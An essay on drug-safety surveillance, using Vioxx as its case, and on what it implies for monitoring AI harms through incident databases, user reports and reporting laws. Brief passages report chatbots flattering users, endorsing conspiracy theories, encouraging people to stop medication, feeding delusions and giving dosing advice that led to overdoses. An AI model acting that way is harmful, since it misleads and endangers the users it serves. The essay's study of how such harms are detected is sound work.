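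VigiBase eventually held 2,422 of these reports, and 93 percent of them concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. That is unsurprising, since hardly anyone could take Vioxx afterwards. More important, the reports arrived late, with the largest increases in the third quarter of 2006 and the second quarter of 2008, years after the drug had left the market.

However, the search was incomplete. The paper lists three MedDRA terms, "acute myocardial infarction," "silent myocardial infarction" and "ECG signs of myocardial ischemia," but not plain "myocardial infarction," the ordinary medical name for a heart attack. MedDRA treats this as a separate term, and Wahab and colleagues included it in their Australian search.

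An older document suggests that the search did miss reports, although the omission could be a slip in the printed list. *Rofecoxib en cardiale bijwerkingen* (2000), from the Dutch pharmacovigilance center Lareb, records that Lareb looked up Vioxx in the WHO database in November 2000 and found four reports under "myocardial infarction." That was three years before the date Patadia and colleagues give for the first report.

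Four reports would not have made a signal by the EB05 test. In the approximation above, four reports cannot reach an EB05 of 2 however small the expected count is. The Australian data, which do include the plain term, give a better idea of when a signal might have appeared:

| Reports up to the end of | Heart attacks on Vioxx | PRR | Signal by the PRR rule? | Approximate EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
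| 2001 | 3 | 2.11 | No | 0.6 |
| 2002 | 6 | 2.70 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 2003 | 15 | 5.25 | Yes | 2.6 |
| 2004 | 51 | 14.00 | Yes | 8.8 |

The first four columns come from Wahab and colleagues, and the last is calculated from their figures using the approximation. The PRR rule gives a signal by the end of 2002 and the EB05 rule by the end of 2003, so the choice of threshold alone shifts the date by about a year. Australia is a small country and its reporting habits may differ from those elsewhere, but a search of VigiBase with the plain term might well have produced a signal before the withdrawal.

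Even the earlier Australian date was more than two years after Merck released the VIGOR results. The detection may not have been independent of VIGOR, because some of the doctors who reported heart attacks in 2001 and 2002 could have heard about the trial. Wahab and colleagues acknowledge that publicity may have affected reporting, and that the way they grouped terms may not be standard in routine screening.

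### The Dutch warning of 2000

The claim that Lareb found a cardiovascular signal in October 2000 is broadly right, though its assessment is dated November and covers reports up to October 23. Vioxx had been on sale in the Netherlands since April, and Lareb had received 62 reports on the drug. Eight reports were of suspected heart problems, and four of those eight patients had died.

One of the four patients who died was an 86-year-old man who had had bypass surgery in 1988. He developed chest pain eight hours after his first tablet, went into the hospital the next day with a large heart attack, and died. The other three deaths were less clear. One patient died suddenly after two days of chest pain, another died suddenly of what the reporter thought might be a rhythm disturbance, and a third may already have had acute heart trouble when the doctor prescribed Vioxx. All four had a history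 of heart or circulatory disease.

Lareb calculated a reporting odds ratio of 12.4 for death, not heart attack, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 35. The ratio was 12.0 when the comparison was limited to reports on similar painkillers. Much of the signal came from one family doctor, who had reported two of the four deaths. Without those two reports, the ratio would have been about 6.

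These details explain how Lareb could find a signal in 2000 when heart attack reports in VigiBase showed none. Lareb was looking at deaths, and only one of its four reports clearly described a heart attack, so an analyst counting heart attack codes would have found little in the same files. Lareb's staff could also read the case histories and ask for more information. VigiBase contained 113 reports of death on Vioxx, and heart problems may have played a part in 28 of them, but the entries were so brief that Lareb's staff found them hard to analyze.

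The reviewers called the number of reports relatively high and recommended continuing to watch the drug closely, but they did not conclude that Vioxx caused heart attacks. By December 1 the total had risen to 83 reports and five deaths, all within eight days of starting Vioxx. In March 2001 a Dutch drug bulletin published Lareb's warning to doctors, *Rofecoxib (Vioxx®) en mogelijke cardiale bijwerkingen* (2001). It called a causal link uncertain, advised vigilance and asked doctors to report further cases.

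The WHO database also contained a related signal by mid-2000. *A comparison of renal-related adverse drug reactions between rofecoxib and celecoxib* (Zhao, Reynolds and colleagues, 2001) examined kidney-related problems with Vioxx and its rival Celebrex (celecoxib). Reports of heart failure were about five times as common as expected for Vioxx and 1.4 times for Celebrex. Reports of high blood pressure were also more common than expected for both drugs, and more so for Vioxx. Heart failure is a different condition from a heart attack, but Zhao and colleagues warned that the kidney effects might raise the risk of serious heart problems and strokes.

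### The reports doctors did not send

Most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by other means. The median under-reporting rate was 94 percent, or about one report for every 17 reactions, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 percent. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

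Under-reporting distorts the PRR when doctors report some reactions to a drug much less often than others. If they reported 6 percent of the cases of every reaction to every drug, all four numbers in the table would shrink in proportion and the ratio would stay the same. The signal would still appear, but it would take longer to collect enough reports.

This seems to have happened with Vioxx. In APPROVe, the drug caused about 4 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. If doctors had reported 6 percent of them, every million patient-years of use would have produced about 250 reports. But in November 2000, about a year and a half after the FDA approved Vioxx, Lareb found only four heart attack reports in the WHO database. Nobody knows exactly how much of the drug people had taken by then, but the reporting rate must have been far below 6 percent. The studies behind the 94 percent figure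 mostly concerned reactions doctors already knew about or suspected. Few doctors in 2000 had reason to suspect that a painkiller had caused a heart attack, and doctors don't report side effects they don't suspect. AI incident databases have the same limitation.

Timing also affects whether people suspect a drug. The deaths reported to Lareb all came within days of the first tablet, when a new drug is an obvious possible cause. A heart attack after two years of daily use looks like ordinary heart disease. Moslemzadeh and colleagues list delayed reactions and common illnesses among the main weaknesses of spontaneous reporting, and a heart attack after long use of Vioxx fell into both categories.

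### The reports that came after the publicity

Once a risk is in the news, more people report it. Doctors remember old cases, patients connect their illness with the drug, and lawyers file reports for clients. Pharmacovigilance researchers call this stimulated reporting. In Australia, heart attack reports on Vioxx rose from 15 to 51 in 2004. In VigiBase, EB05 rose from 2.94 at the end of 2004 to more than 48 at its peaks in 2006 and 2008.

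The trials put the relative risk of a heart attack at between 2 and 5, so the reporting ratio overstated the risk at least tenfold. The ratio measures how strongly people associate a drug with a reaction. That association was too weak to reveal the harm until the withdrawal, then became far stronger than the harm justified. Even so, the 2,422 reports in VigiBase amount to less than a tenth of Graham's lowest estimate of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States alone.

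Lawyers' reports on Vioxx in the United States are hard to date. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical* (Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, 2017) found that these reports grew substantially between the publication of VIGOR in November 2000 and the label change in April 2002, while doctors' reports stayed level. But the FDA's data identify who filed a report only from the second quarter of 2002. The researchers probably sorted reports by the date of the event, so a report filed by a lawyer in 2005 about a heart attack in 2001 would count under 2001.

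The same caution applies to their finding that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of Vioxx reports from 1999 onward. Sorting reports by event date can make late reports look like an early signal that nobody could have seen at the time. Anyone testing whether a reporting system would have caught a harm needs to use the date each report arrived.

Publicity about one drug can also affect reports about similar drugs. Maciejewski and colleagues found that many reports of heart attacks and strokes on Celebrex before 2005 came from lawyers and unidentified people. The share of such reports later fell to its background level. This burst of reports is poor evidence that Celebrex carries a heart risk of its own, though it may carry some.

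### Rare and distinctive reactions

Regulators still depend on spontaneous reports because these reports work well for a different kind of harm. For example, the manufacturer of the heartburn drug cisapride ended ordinary sales in the United States in 2000 after reports of serious heart rhythm disturbances, including torsades de pointes. In DuMouchel's analysis with the Bayesian method, cisapride's shrunken ratio for torsades was about 20, and the ratio for the antibiotic erythromycin was similar.

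DuMouchel then treated the combination of the two as a third drug, and its score was nearly 230. A trial would have had little chance of finding this, because few participants would have taken both drugs and very few of those would have developed torsades. Spontaneous reports cover everyone who takes a drug, including people on combinations that nobody has tested.

Doctors fail to report most rare reactions too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition, often caused by drugs, in which the skin detaches in sheets. Canadian researchers counted 674 episodes over six years, and the national reporting program had received reports of only 4 percent of them, or about 27, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022). But the condition is so rare that even five of those reports naming the same new drug would have stood out.

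## Incident reports and databases for AI

The closest AI counterpart to VigiBase is the incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms, usually drawn from news stories. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-governmental group, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. In mid-2026 they held 1,460 and 9,218 incidents respectively, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The FDA receives about as many drug reports every two days as the two databases hold combined.

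### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit articles, most of which they happened to come across in the news. Human editors group articles about the same event into a single incident. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had made 84 percent of the 5,866 submissions.

The OECD monitor is largely automated. It takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (situations that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. It groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later, for instance when a family sues, can count as a second incident.

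These methods make counting difficult. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches for that year. Two of them described large-scale harm, one using OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thinking. Those two entries raised the estimated number of harms from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025.

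A case has to pass six filters to be included in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI contributed to it, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would be included.

Some kinds of harm are far more likely than others to reach an incident database. A fatal robotaxi crash or a shocking chatbot reply that spreads online is very likely to be recorded. As an example of a harm that is unlikely to be recorded, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

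A harm like that of Vioxx would usually fail at the second filter, because the people it injured would blame something else. Journalists also need an event with a date and a victim to write about. A slightly higher rate of harm has neither until someone publishes a study of it, and by then the study has detected the harm before the database could.

### Checking news counts against mandatory crash reports

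Researchers can check news-based incident counts for self-driving cars because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025, based on 565 media reports.

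From 2019 on, when the two sources overlap, the database recorded at most four incidents a month and California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were barely correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also used each series separately to sort the months into six phases, such as rapid expansion or a steady high level of harm. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. The paper counts 85 overlapping months, but its stated dates span only 74, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

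The mean reporting delay was 170 days. A few very late articles probably account for much of that, since the curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. Lateness does not explain the mismatch, because the correlation never rose above 0.20 even when the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The larger problem was missing cases. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies in California reported collisions every month.

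The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which also covers crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while California's reports include minor collisions that few journalists would cover. Even so, crashes should be easy to monitor through the news, because they happen at a known time and place and anyone can see that a self-driving car was involved. If the database cannot track the trend in crashes, it is very unlikely to track a harm that nobody connects with AI.

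Reading the articles was more useful than counting them. From the stories alone, Abraham and colleagues could tell when Waymo and Cruise brought self-driving cars to California, and when Cruise stopped after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Lareb's reviewers had the same experience with Vioxx, but they were working before anyone knew the answer, while Abraham and colleagues already knew what had happened.

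### Testing whether one group reports too often

An alternative is to collect reports from the people who use a system, as drug regulators do. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how to test such reports for evidence that a system harms one group more than others. Suppose a group makes up a share p of all users and a share q of all reports. For a chosen factor β, the test compares two hypotheses:

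H₀: q < βp

H₁: q > βp

Rejecting H₀ shows that the group files more than its share of reports, which could mean that it suffers more harm or only that it complains more readily. To separate the two, the method needs an assumption about reporting rates. Let ρ be the number of reports divided by the number of harms among all users, and let ρ_G be the same ratio within the group. The group's over-representation is then the product of its relative risk (RR) and its relative readiness to report:

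q / p = RR × (ρ_G / ρ)

If the rate at which a group reports its harms, ρ_G, is at most b times the average rate, ρ, the group's relative risk is at least β / b, where β is the minimum over-representation shown by the test. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of users and the test shows that it files at least 35 percent of reports, so β is 1.75. If no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

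This relative risk compares the group with the average user, not with people who don't use the system. The test therefore misses a harm that affects all users equally, because every group still has its normal share of reports. Applied to heart attack reports for Vioxx, the test would probably have picked out older patients without showing that the drug raised the risk.

The test can run after every new report without producing the extra false alarms that repeated testing usually causes. One version works like a series of bets against H₀, starting with a stake of 1. If a group has 10 percent of users and β = 2, H₀ caps its share of reports at 20 percent. With one simple bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share is exactly 20 percent, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8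 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that it ever grows to 290 is then at most 1 in 290. If the group files half the reports, the stake passes 290 after about 31 reports in total.

The threshold of 290 comes from the researchers' first example, where they tested 29 groups and accepted a 10 percent chance of any false alarm (29 / 0.1 = 290). The real method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

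That first example used reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects, and the researchers grouped them by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. It would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, two days before the FDA opened vaccination to ages 12 to 15. Raising β to 3 would have delayed the first alarm by only 13 days. Studies confirming the higher risk in young men came out later.

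This was a favorable case because myocarditis is rare. Doctors expect at most about two cases per million doses by chance, so it resembles torsades de pointes more than a heart attack. The researchers also knew which illness to look for, although they reasonably point out that published case studies had raised suspicion of it by early 2021.

The second example was harder, and its reports were simulated. An earlier analysis of US mortgage applications from 2019 had found racial disparities in approvals even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took applications to three large lenders and counted it as a harm when a lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to income. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain:

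| Who complains | Highest readiness to report in any group, relative to average | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 4,629 |

The numbers of reports for the betting test are averages over 100 random orderings. With β = 1.2, the groups the test flagged first had an average true relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70, so it was finding real disparities. A faster, less strict version did worse in one setting, where the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

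The second column shows that the assumption on reporting may not hold, because at least one group exceeded the worked case's limit of 1.25 in all three simulations. If b is 2.7, an over-representation of 1.75 implies only that the relative risk is at least 0.65, which is no evidence of harm. An administrator cannot determine b from the reports alone and would have to estimate it from other data or guess.

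### When nobody knows who the users are

The test also assumes that p, the group's share of users, is known. For vaccines, p was nearly known because the US government publishes vaccination rates by age and by sex, though the researchers had to estimate the share for each combination, such as boys aged 12 to 17, by multiplying the two. For a chatbot, usually only the developer has comparable figures, and it may not know the age of someone who uses the chatbot without an account.

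An error in p directly changes the estimated relative risk. Suppose teenagers file 35 percent of the complaints about a chatbot and an outside group believes they are 20 percent of its users. The over-representation is 1.75, and with b at 1.25 the relative risk seems to be at least 1.4. If teenagers are really 28 percent of users, the over-representation is 1.25 and the evidence of extra harm disappears. Collecting more complaints would improve only the estimate of q, so the test would give the wrong answer with greater statistical confidence. It could also raise an alarm simply because teenagers had started using the product more.

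The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) can be calculated without knowing how many people use a product, but an AI version would require a shared database with many reports, each naming the product and describing the harm in standard terms. The existing incident databases are too small for that, and they collect events reported in the news instead of individual experiences.

### Collecting individual experiences

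In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader scheme in which people affected by a particular AI system would report their experiences with it, an administrator would pool the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. They found no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Social media sometimes serves as an informal reporting system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but, according to Dai and colleagues, did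 not lead to a comparably decisive response.

One reason is that OpenAI could fix the first problem by restoring the old model. But it was also much easier to notice, because it appeared suddenly, affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. The delusions developed slowly in a small number of people, and each case seemed like an isolated tragedy.

A developer or an outside group could run a formal scheme. A developer knows who its users are and can change the product, but it can ignore or hide what it finds. An outside group has more reason to publish but lacks the figures on users, and several such projects have closed or depended on grants. People may also organize campaigns of false complaints, or not complain at all. Dai and colleagues accept these objections and argue that only a real trial can show how serious they are.

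### What the law requires companies to report

Some companies already have a legal duty to report AI incidents. The main rules in the European Union, California and New York cover different companies and events:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
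| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that the Act classes as a systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The same kinds of event |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* in the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires the reports to be public, and that the EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive.

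All of these rules apply to incidents, not to raised rates of harm. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot for a year, and it raises their rate of hospital admission for depression from 10 to 11 per 1,000. Of the 110,000 admissions that year, the chatbot caused 10,000. The chance that it caused any one patient's admission is about one in eleven.

Under the EU AI Act, an event is a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it and the result was grave enough, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Many of these admissions would be grave enough, but nobody could say which of them the chatbot had led to. SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten thousand separate admissions over a year are not a single incident, and they involve no security breach or loss of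 control. The RAISE Act's categories exclude them for the same reasons. A developer that found the increase in its own data would have no clear duty under these rules to report it.

### The case for a wider reporting system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends that government collect reports of harm from AI much as it does for drugs and aircraft. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The main argument is that regulators would not have to list every possible harm in advance, because they would learn about unexpected problems from the reports. They could then warn other developers whose systems might have the same problems.

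One objection to an incident-reporting system is its cost. Bommasani and colleagues expect it to be cheaper than most other forms of regulation, because companies have to act only when an event occurs. But they also cite an estimate that the US government's new system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, which they consider mostly justified by the attacks it could help prevent. Someone also has to read and investigate the reports, and agencies that oversee AI are short of staff.

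Noise is a more serious problem for diffuse harms. To keep trivial reports from burying important ones, Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a short, precise list of reportable harms and expanding it later. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) reviewed US reporting systems for medicine, transport and computer security in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They similarly propose limiting compulsory reports to severe, narrowly defined events and leaving milder harms to voluntary reports. The two recommendations are not independent, since Gailmard and Spence also worked on the California report.

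The advice is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it weakens the main argument for the system. A short list of severe events will miss harms that nobody anticipated, as well as ordinary problems that become slightly more common. Voluntary reports would have to reveal those, but people file them only when they already suspect the product. The California report itself says reporting should complement randomized trials and large studies, not replace them.

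Researchers in medicine use the term algorithmovigilance, coined by Peter Embi in 2021, for monitoring AI in healthcare with methods borrowed from pharmacovigilance. Balendran's *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* summarizes a 2024 paper that recommended adapting five of these methods: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard terms, assessment of causes, and warnings to doctors and patients. Assessing causes is also difficult. AI has one advantage here, since a saved conversation can show exactly what the system told the user, but the conversation cannot show what the user would have done without that advice.

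### Drug reactions after a chatbot's advice

Drug-safety centers can catch some AI harms with the reporting systems they already have. In August 2026, staff at pharmacovigilance centers in five French cities published *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026). Case reports suit this kind of harm. If a patient asks a chatbot about a dose, takes ten times too much and collapses that evening, the doctor has good reason to ask where the dose came from, and the conversation may still be on the patient's phone.

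However, a report to the FDA could easily leave out the chatbot, because it would name the drug as the suspect product. The chatbot would be mentioned only in the written account, and only if the doctor had asked about it. An analyst who counted only the coded fields would see one more overdose of a familiar medicine. To find these cases reliably, regulators would need to add a field for the source of the advice or search the written accounts for mentions of chatbots.

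## Finding drug harms in routine health records

Doctors recorded their patients' Vioxx prescriptions and heart attacks even when they did not suspect a link. In active surveillance, researchers search such records for harms across a defined population instead of waiting for reports. The records show how many people took a drug and for how long, so researchers can calculate a rate of harm, which they cannot do from side-effect reports. Several later studies concluded that researchers could have detected Vioxx's heart risk in health records between 2000 and 2002, although the earliest of these dates are the least reliable.

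### Linking prescriptions to diagnoses

When an American pharmacy fills a prescription, it sends the patient's insurer a claim that lists the drug, the strength, the date and how many days the supply should last. If the patient later has a heart attack, the hospital sends a claim with a diagnosis code. Both claims carry the same membership number, so a computer can match them and check whether the patient should still have had tablets on the day of the heart attack. Enrollment files show who was insured and when, so researchers can calculate person-years. In Britain, researchers can use family doctors' records, which often also include smoking and weight.

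The links are imperfect because a filled prescription doesn't show how the patient took the tablets. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, a study of Kaiser Permanente's records, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) found that some patients with 25-milligram Vioxx tablets were taking two a day, while others with 50-milligram tablets were taking half. A panel that didn't know which patients had had heart attacks reviewed the prescription histories to correct the doses. The diagnoses were more dependable, with blood tests confirming 87 percent of the heart attacks among patients admitted to the hospital.

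### Cohort studies with an active comparator

In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take a drug and people who do not, and compare how often each group falls ill. People who take no painkiller differ from arthritis patients in many ways, so researchers often compare the drug with an active comparator, which is another treatment for the same complaint. Both groups then have pain bad enough for a doctor to prescribe something.

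Some confounding remains if doctors choose between the two drugs based on the patient's health. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* reports that in Dutch family practices in 2001, patients starting Vioxx were about twice as likely to have a history of stomach or bowel trouble as patients starting other anti-inflammatory painkillers. Vioxx patients with that history were also more likely to have heart or circulatory disease than those without it.

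Suppose that people over 70 have 15 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years and younger people have 5, whichever painkiller they take. If 60 percent of Vioxx users and 30 percent of ibuprofen users are over 70, the two groups will have 11 and 8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. A harmless drug will then seem to raise the risk by 38 percent. Researchers can remove this error by comparing people of the same age. They can adjust for other recorded differences in a similar way, but not for differences the records leave out.

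### Nested case-control studies and the Kaiser patients

A nested case-control study starts with the people in a cohort who fell ill, called cases. For each case, researchers pick a few similar people who were still well on the date the case fell ill, called controls, and check which drugs the cases and controls were taking. This gives nearly the same answer as analyzing the whole cohort, with far less computation.

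Graham and colleagues used this design on 1.39 million Kaiser patients who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death and matched each to about four controls by age, sex and region. Few of these patients were taking Vioxx or its rival Celebrex:

| Taking on that date | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
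| Vioxx | 68 | 196 |
| Celebrex | 126 | 491 |

The odds ratio is (68 / 196) / (126 / 491), or about 1.35. When an illness is uncommon, an odds ratio is close to the relative risk. After adjusting for differences in health, Graham and colleagues put the ratio at 1.59, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.32. The adjustment raised the estimate because the Celebrex patients already had more heart disease, so the crude comparison understated the harm. For doses above 25 milligrams, the ratio was 3.58, but only 10 cases and 8 controls were taking that much.

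The result depended on the comparison group. Compared with patients whose last painkiller prescription had run out more than 60 days earlier, Vioxx users had a ratio of 1.34, not quite statistically significant, and Celebrex users had a ratio of 0.84. Some of the gap between the two drugs therefore came from Celebrex users doing unexpectedly well. That may have been chance or leftover confounding, since a trial halted in December 2004 found a substantially higher heart risk on high doses of Celebrex.

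The study also found no sign that naproxen prevented heart attacks, which weakened Merck's explanation of the VIGOR trial. Naproxen users had a ratio of 1.14 compared with the same former users. Insurance records do not show smoking or aspirin bought without a prescription, so the researchers telephoned a random sample of controls. The 817 who answered had similar smoking and aspirin habits whichever painkiller they took, so those two factors are unlikely to explain the results.

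All the data came from before 2002, but the FDA did not post a preliminary version of the study until November 2004, after the withdrawal.

### Case-crossover studies

A case-crossover study includes only people who fell ill, and compares what each person was taking just before the illness with what they were taking earlier. Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied this design to British family doctors' records of patients who had taken Vioxx and then had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. They compared the three months before the event with up to four earlier three-month periods, leaving out the three months in between. Patients were on Vioxx in 42 percent of the periods just before the event and in 29 percent of the earlier ones. The estimated relative risk was 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18).

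Because each patient is compared with himself or herself at different times, fixed factors such as sex, genes or long-standing diabetes cancel out. The comparison can still be biased if something besides the drug changes. An infection, for example, might make someone ache enough to need a painkiller and also bring on a heart attack.

Rising use is a bigger problem with a new drug. If Vioxx were harmless but 10 percent of patients took it in the earlier period and 15 percent in the later one, simply because it was becoming popular, the odds ratio would be (0.15 / 0.85) / (0.10 / 0.90), or about 1.59. Researchers can correct for this with a case-time-control study, which calculates the same ratio in people who did not fall ill and divides the patients' ratio by theirs. If the ratio is 3.2 among the patients and 1.6 among the healthy controls, the estimated effect is 2.

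Moslemzadeh and colleagues also ran a nested case-control study on the same records, comparing current users of Vioxx with people who had stopped more than six months earlier. The relative risk was only 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29). Both designs indicate that the drug was harmful, but the gap between 1.18 and 1.83 shows how much an estimate from records can depend on the method. In the case-control study, patients who had taken Vioxx continuously for three to six months already had a relative risk of 1.28, whereas Merck claimed that the risk began after 18 months.

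### Testing the data as they arrive

A regulator watching a new drug would want to check the records every month or so, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests correct for this. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues used one to monitor vaccines in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*.

The test compares the number of events so far, n, with the number expected from the background rate, E. If comparable patients have 8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, then 1,250 person-years on the drug should produce 10. When n is greater than E, the Poisson log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is:

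LLR = n × ln(n / E) − (n − E)

With 20 heart attacks observed and 10 expected, the log-likelihood ratio is 20 × ln 2 − 10, or 3.86. Raising e to that power gives about 48, so a count of 20 is about 48 times as likely if the drug doubles the heart attack rate as if it has no effect.

If analysts planned to check only once, when the expected count was 10 heart attacks, 16 would be significant at the 5 percent level, with an LLR of just 1.52. If they check continuously, they need a higher threshold to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. That threshold is about 3.6 if they plan to stop when the expected count reaches 20, and almost 4 if they plan to stop at 100. With 10 heart attacks expected, 20 would therefore raise the alarm under the shorter plan, but the longer plan would require 21. Needing a few more events is a small drawback, since analysts can check at any time.

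Smaller effects take much longer to find. A doubled rate typically reaches the threshold when about 10 events are expected, a 50% increase when about 35 are expected, and a 20% increase when more than 200 are expected.

The higher threshold protects only against chance. If patients on the drug are frailer than the analysts assumed, so their true background rate is a fifth higher than the estimate, the test will eventually flag a harmless drug.

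Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tried a test of this kind on past data from nine American health plans. They chose five drug–illness pairs with a known link and two without one. The test flagged four of the five pairs with a known link, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and neither of the other two. The drugs studied included Vioxx, but the range covers all four flagged pairs, so it is only a rough guide to when the test would have flagged Vioxx.

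### When the records could have raised the alarm

Other researchers have reconstructed dates for Vioxx from hospital, insurance and family doctors' records:

| Study | Records | Method | First signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownstein and colleagues | Two Boston hospitals | Monthly count of heart attack admissions | January 2000 |
| Patadia and colleagues | Seven databases in four European countries | Users compared with non-users | July–September 2000 |
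| Danish study cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues | Danish health registers | Case-time-control | After 1.5 years |
| Same Danish study | Danish health registers | Cohort | After 3.5 years |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues | British family doctors | Case-crossover | After 2 years (May 2001) |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues | British family doctors | Nested case-control | After 3 years (May 2002) |

*The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) reports the earliest warning date but uses the weakest method. It tracked the monthly rate of heart attack admissions at two hospitals, without linking prescriptions to patients. It used a control chart, a tool from factory quality control that adds up deviations from a normal level. The chart first raised an alarm in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale, when admissions were 9 percent above normal. A lasting rise began in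 November 2000 and ended in October 2004, one month after the withdrawal. Admissions for aneurysms, appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern.

Heart attack admissions were 18.5 percent higher while Vioxx was on sale than before and after, but that rise was too large for the drug to explain. American pharmacies filled about 25 million Vioxx prescriptions in 2001, its peak year. If each lasted a month, roughly two million people were taking the drug at any time. Even if all of them were over 65, they would have made up about 6 percent of Americans of that age, and doubling their risk would have raised the age group's heart attacks by about 6 percent. If Celebrex also doubled the risk, the two drugs together would have raised the group's heart attacks by about 12 percent.

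The first alarm may also have been luck. Brownstein and colleagues set the chart to give one false alarm every 50 months on average, so the chance of a false alarm in the 13 months up to January 2000 was nearly one in four.

The second-earliest date comes from Patadia and colleagues, who found that heart attacks were 4.5 times as common among Vioxx users as among non-users in the third quarter of 2000, four years before they found a signal in VigiBase. They acknowledge that their method did not correct for confounding and that the increase might reflect bias. The databases recorded 49 heart attacks over about 5,560 person-years on Vioxx in 2000, or 8.8 per 1,000 person-years, which is within the range of 7.9 to 12.4 that Graham used as the background rate for people on similar painkillers. European rates may have been lower, but much of the 4.5-fold difference probably came from comparing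 arthritis patients with healthier people. The ratio fell to about 2 over the next few years, close to what the APPROVe trial later found.

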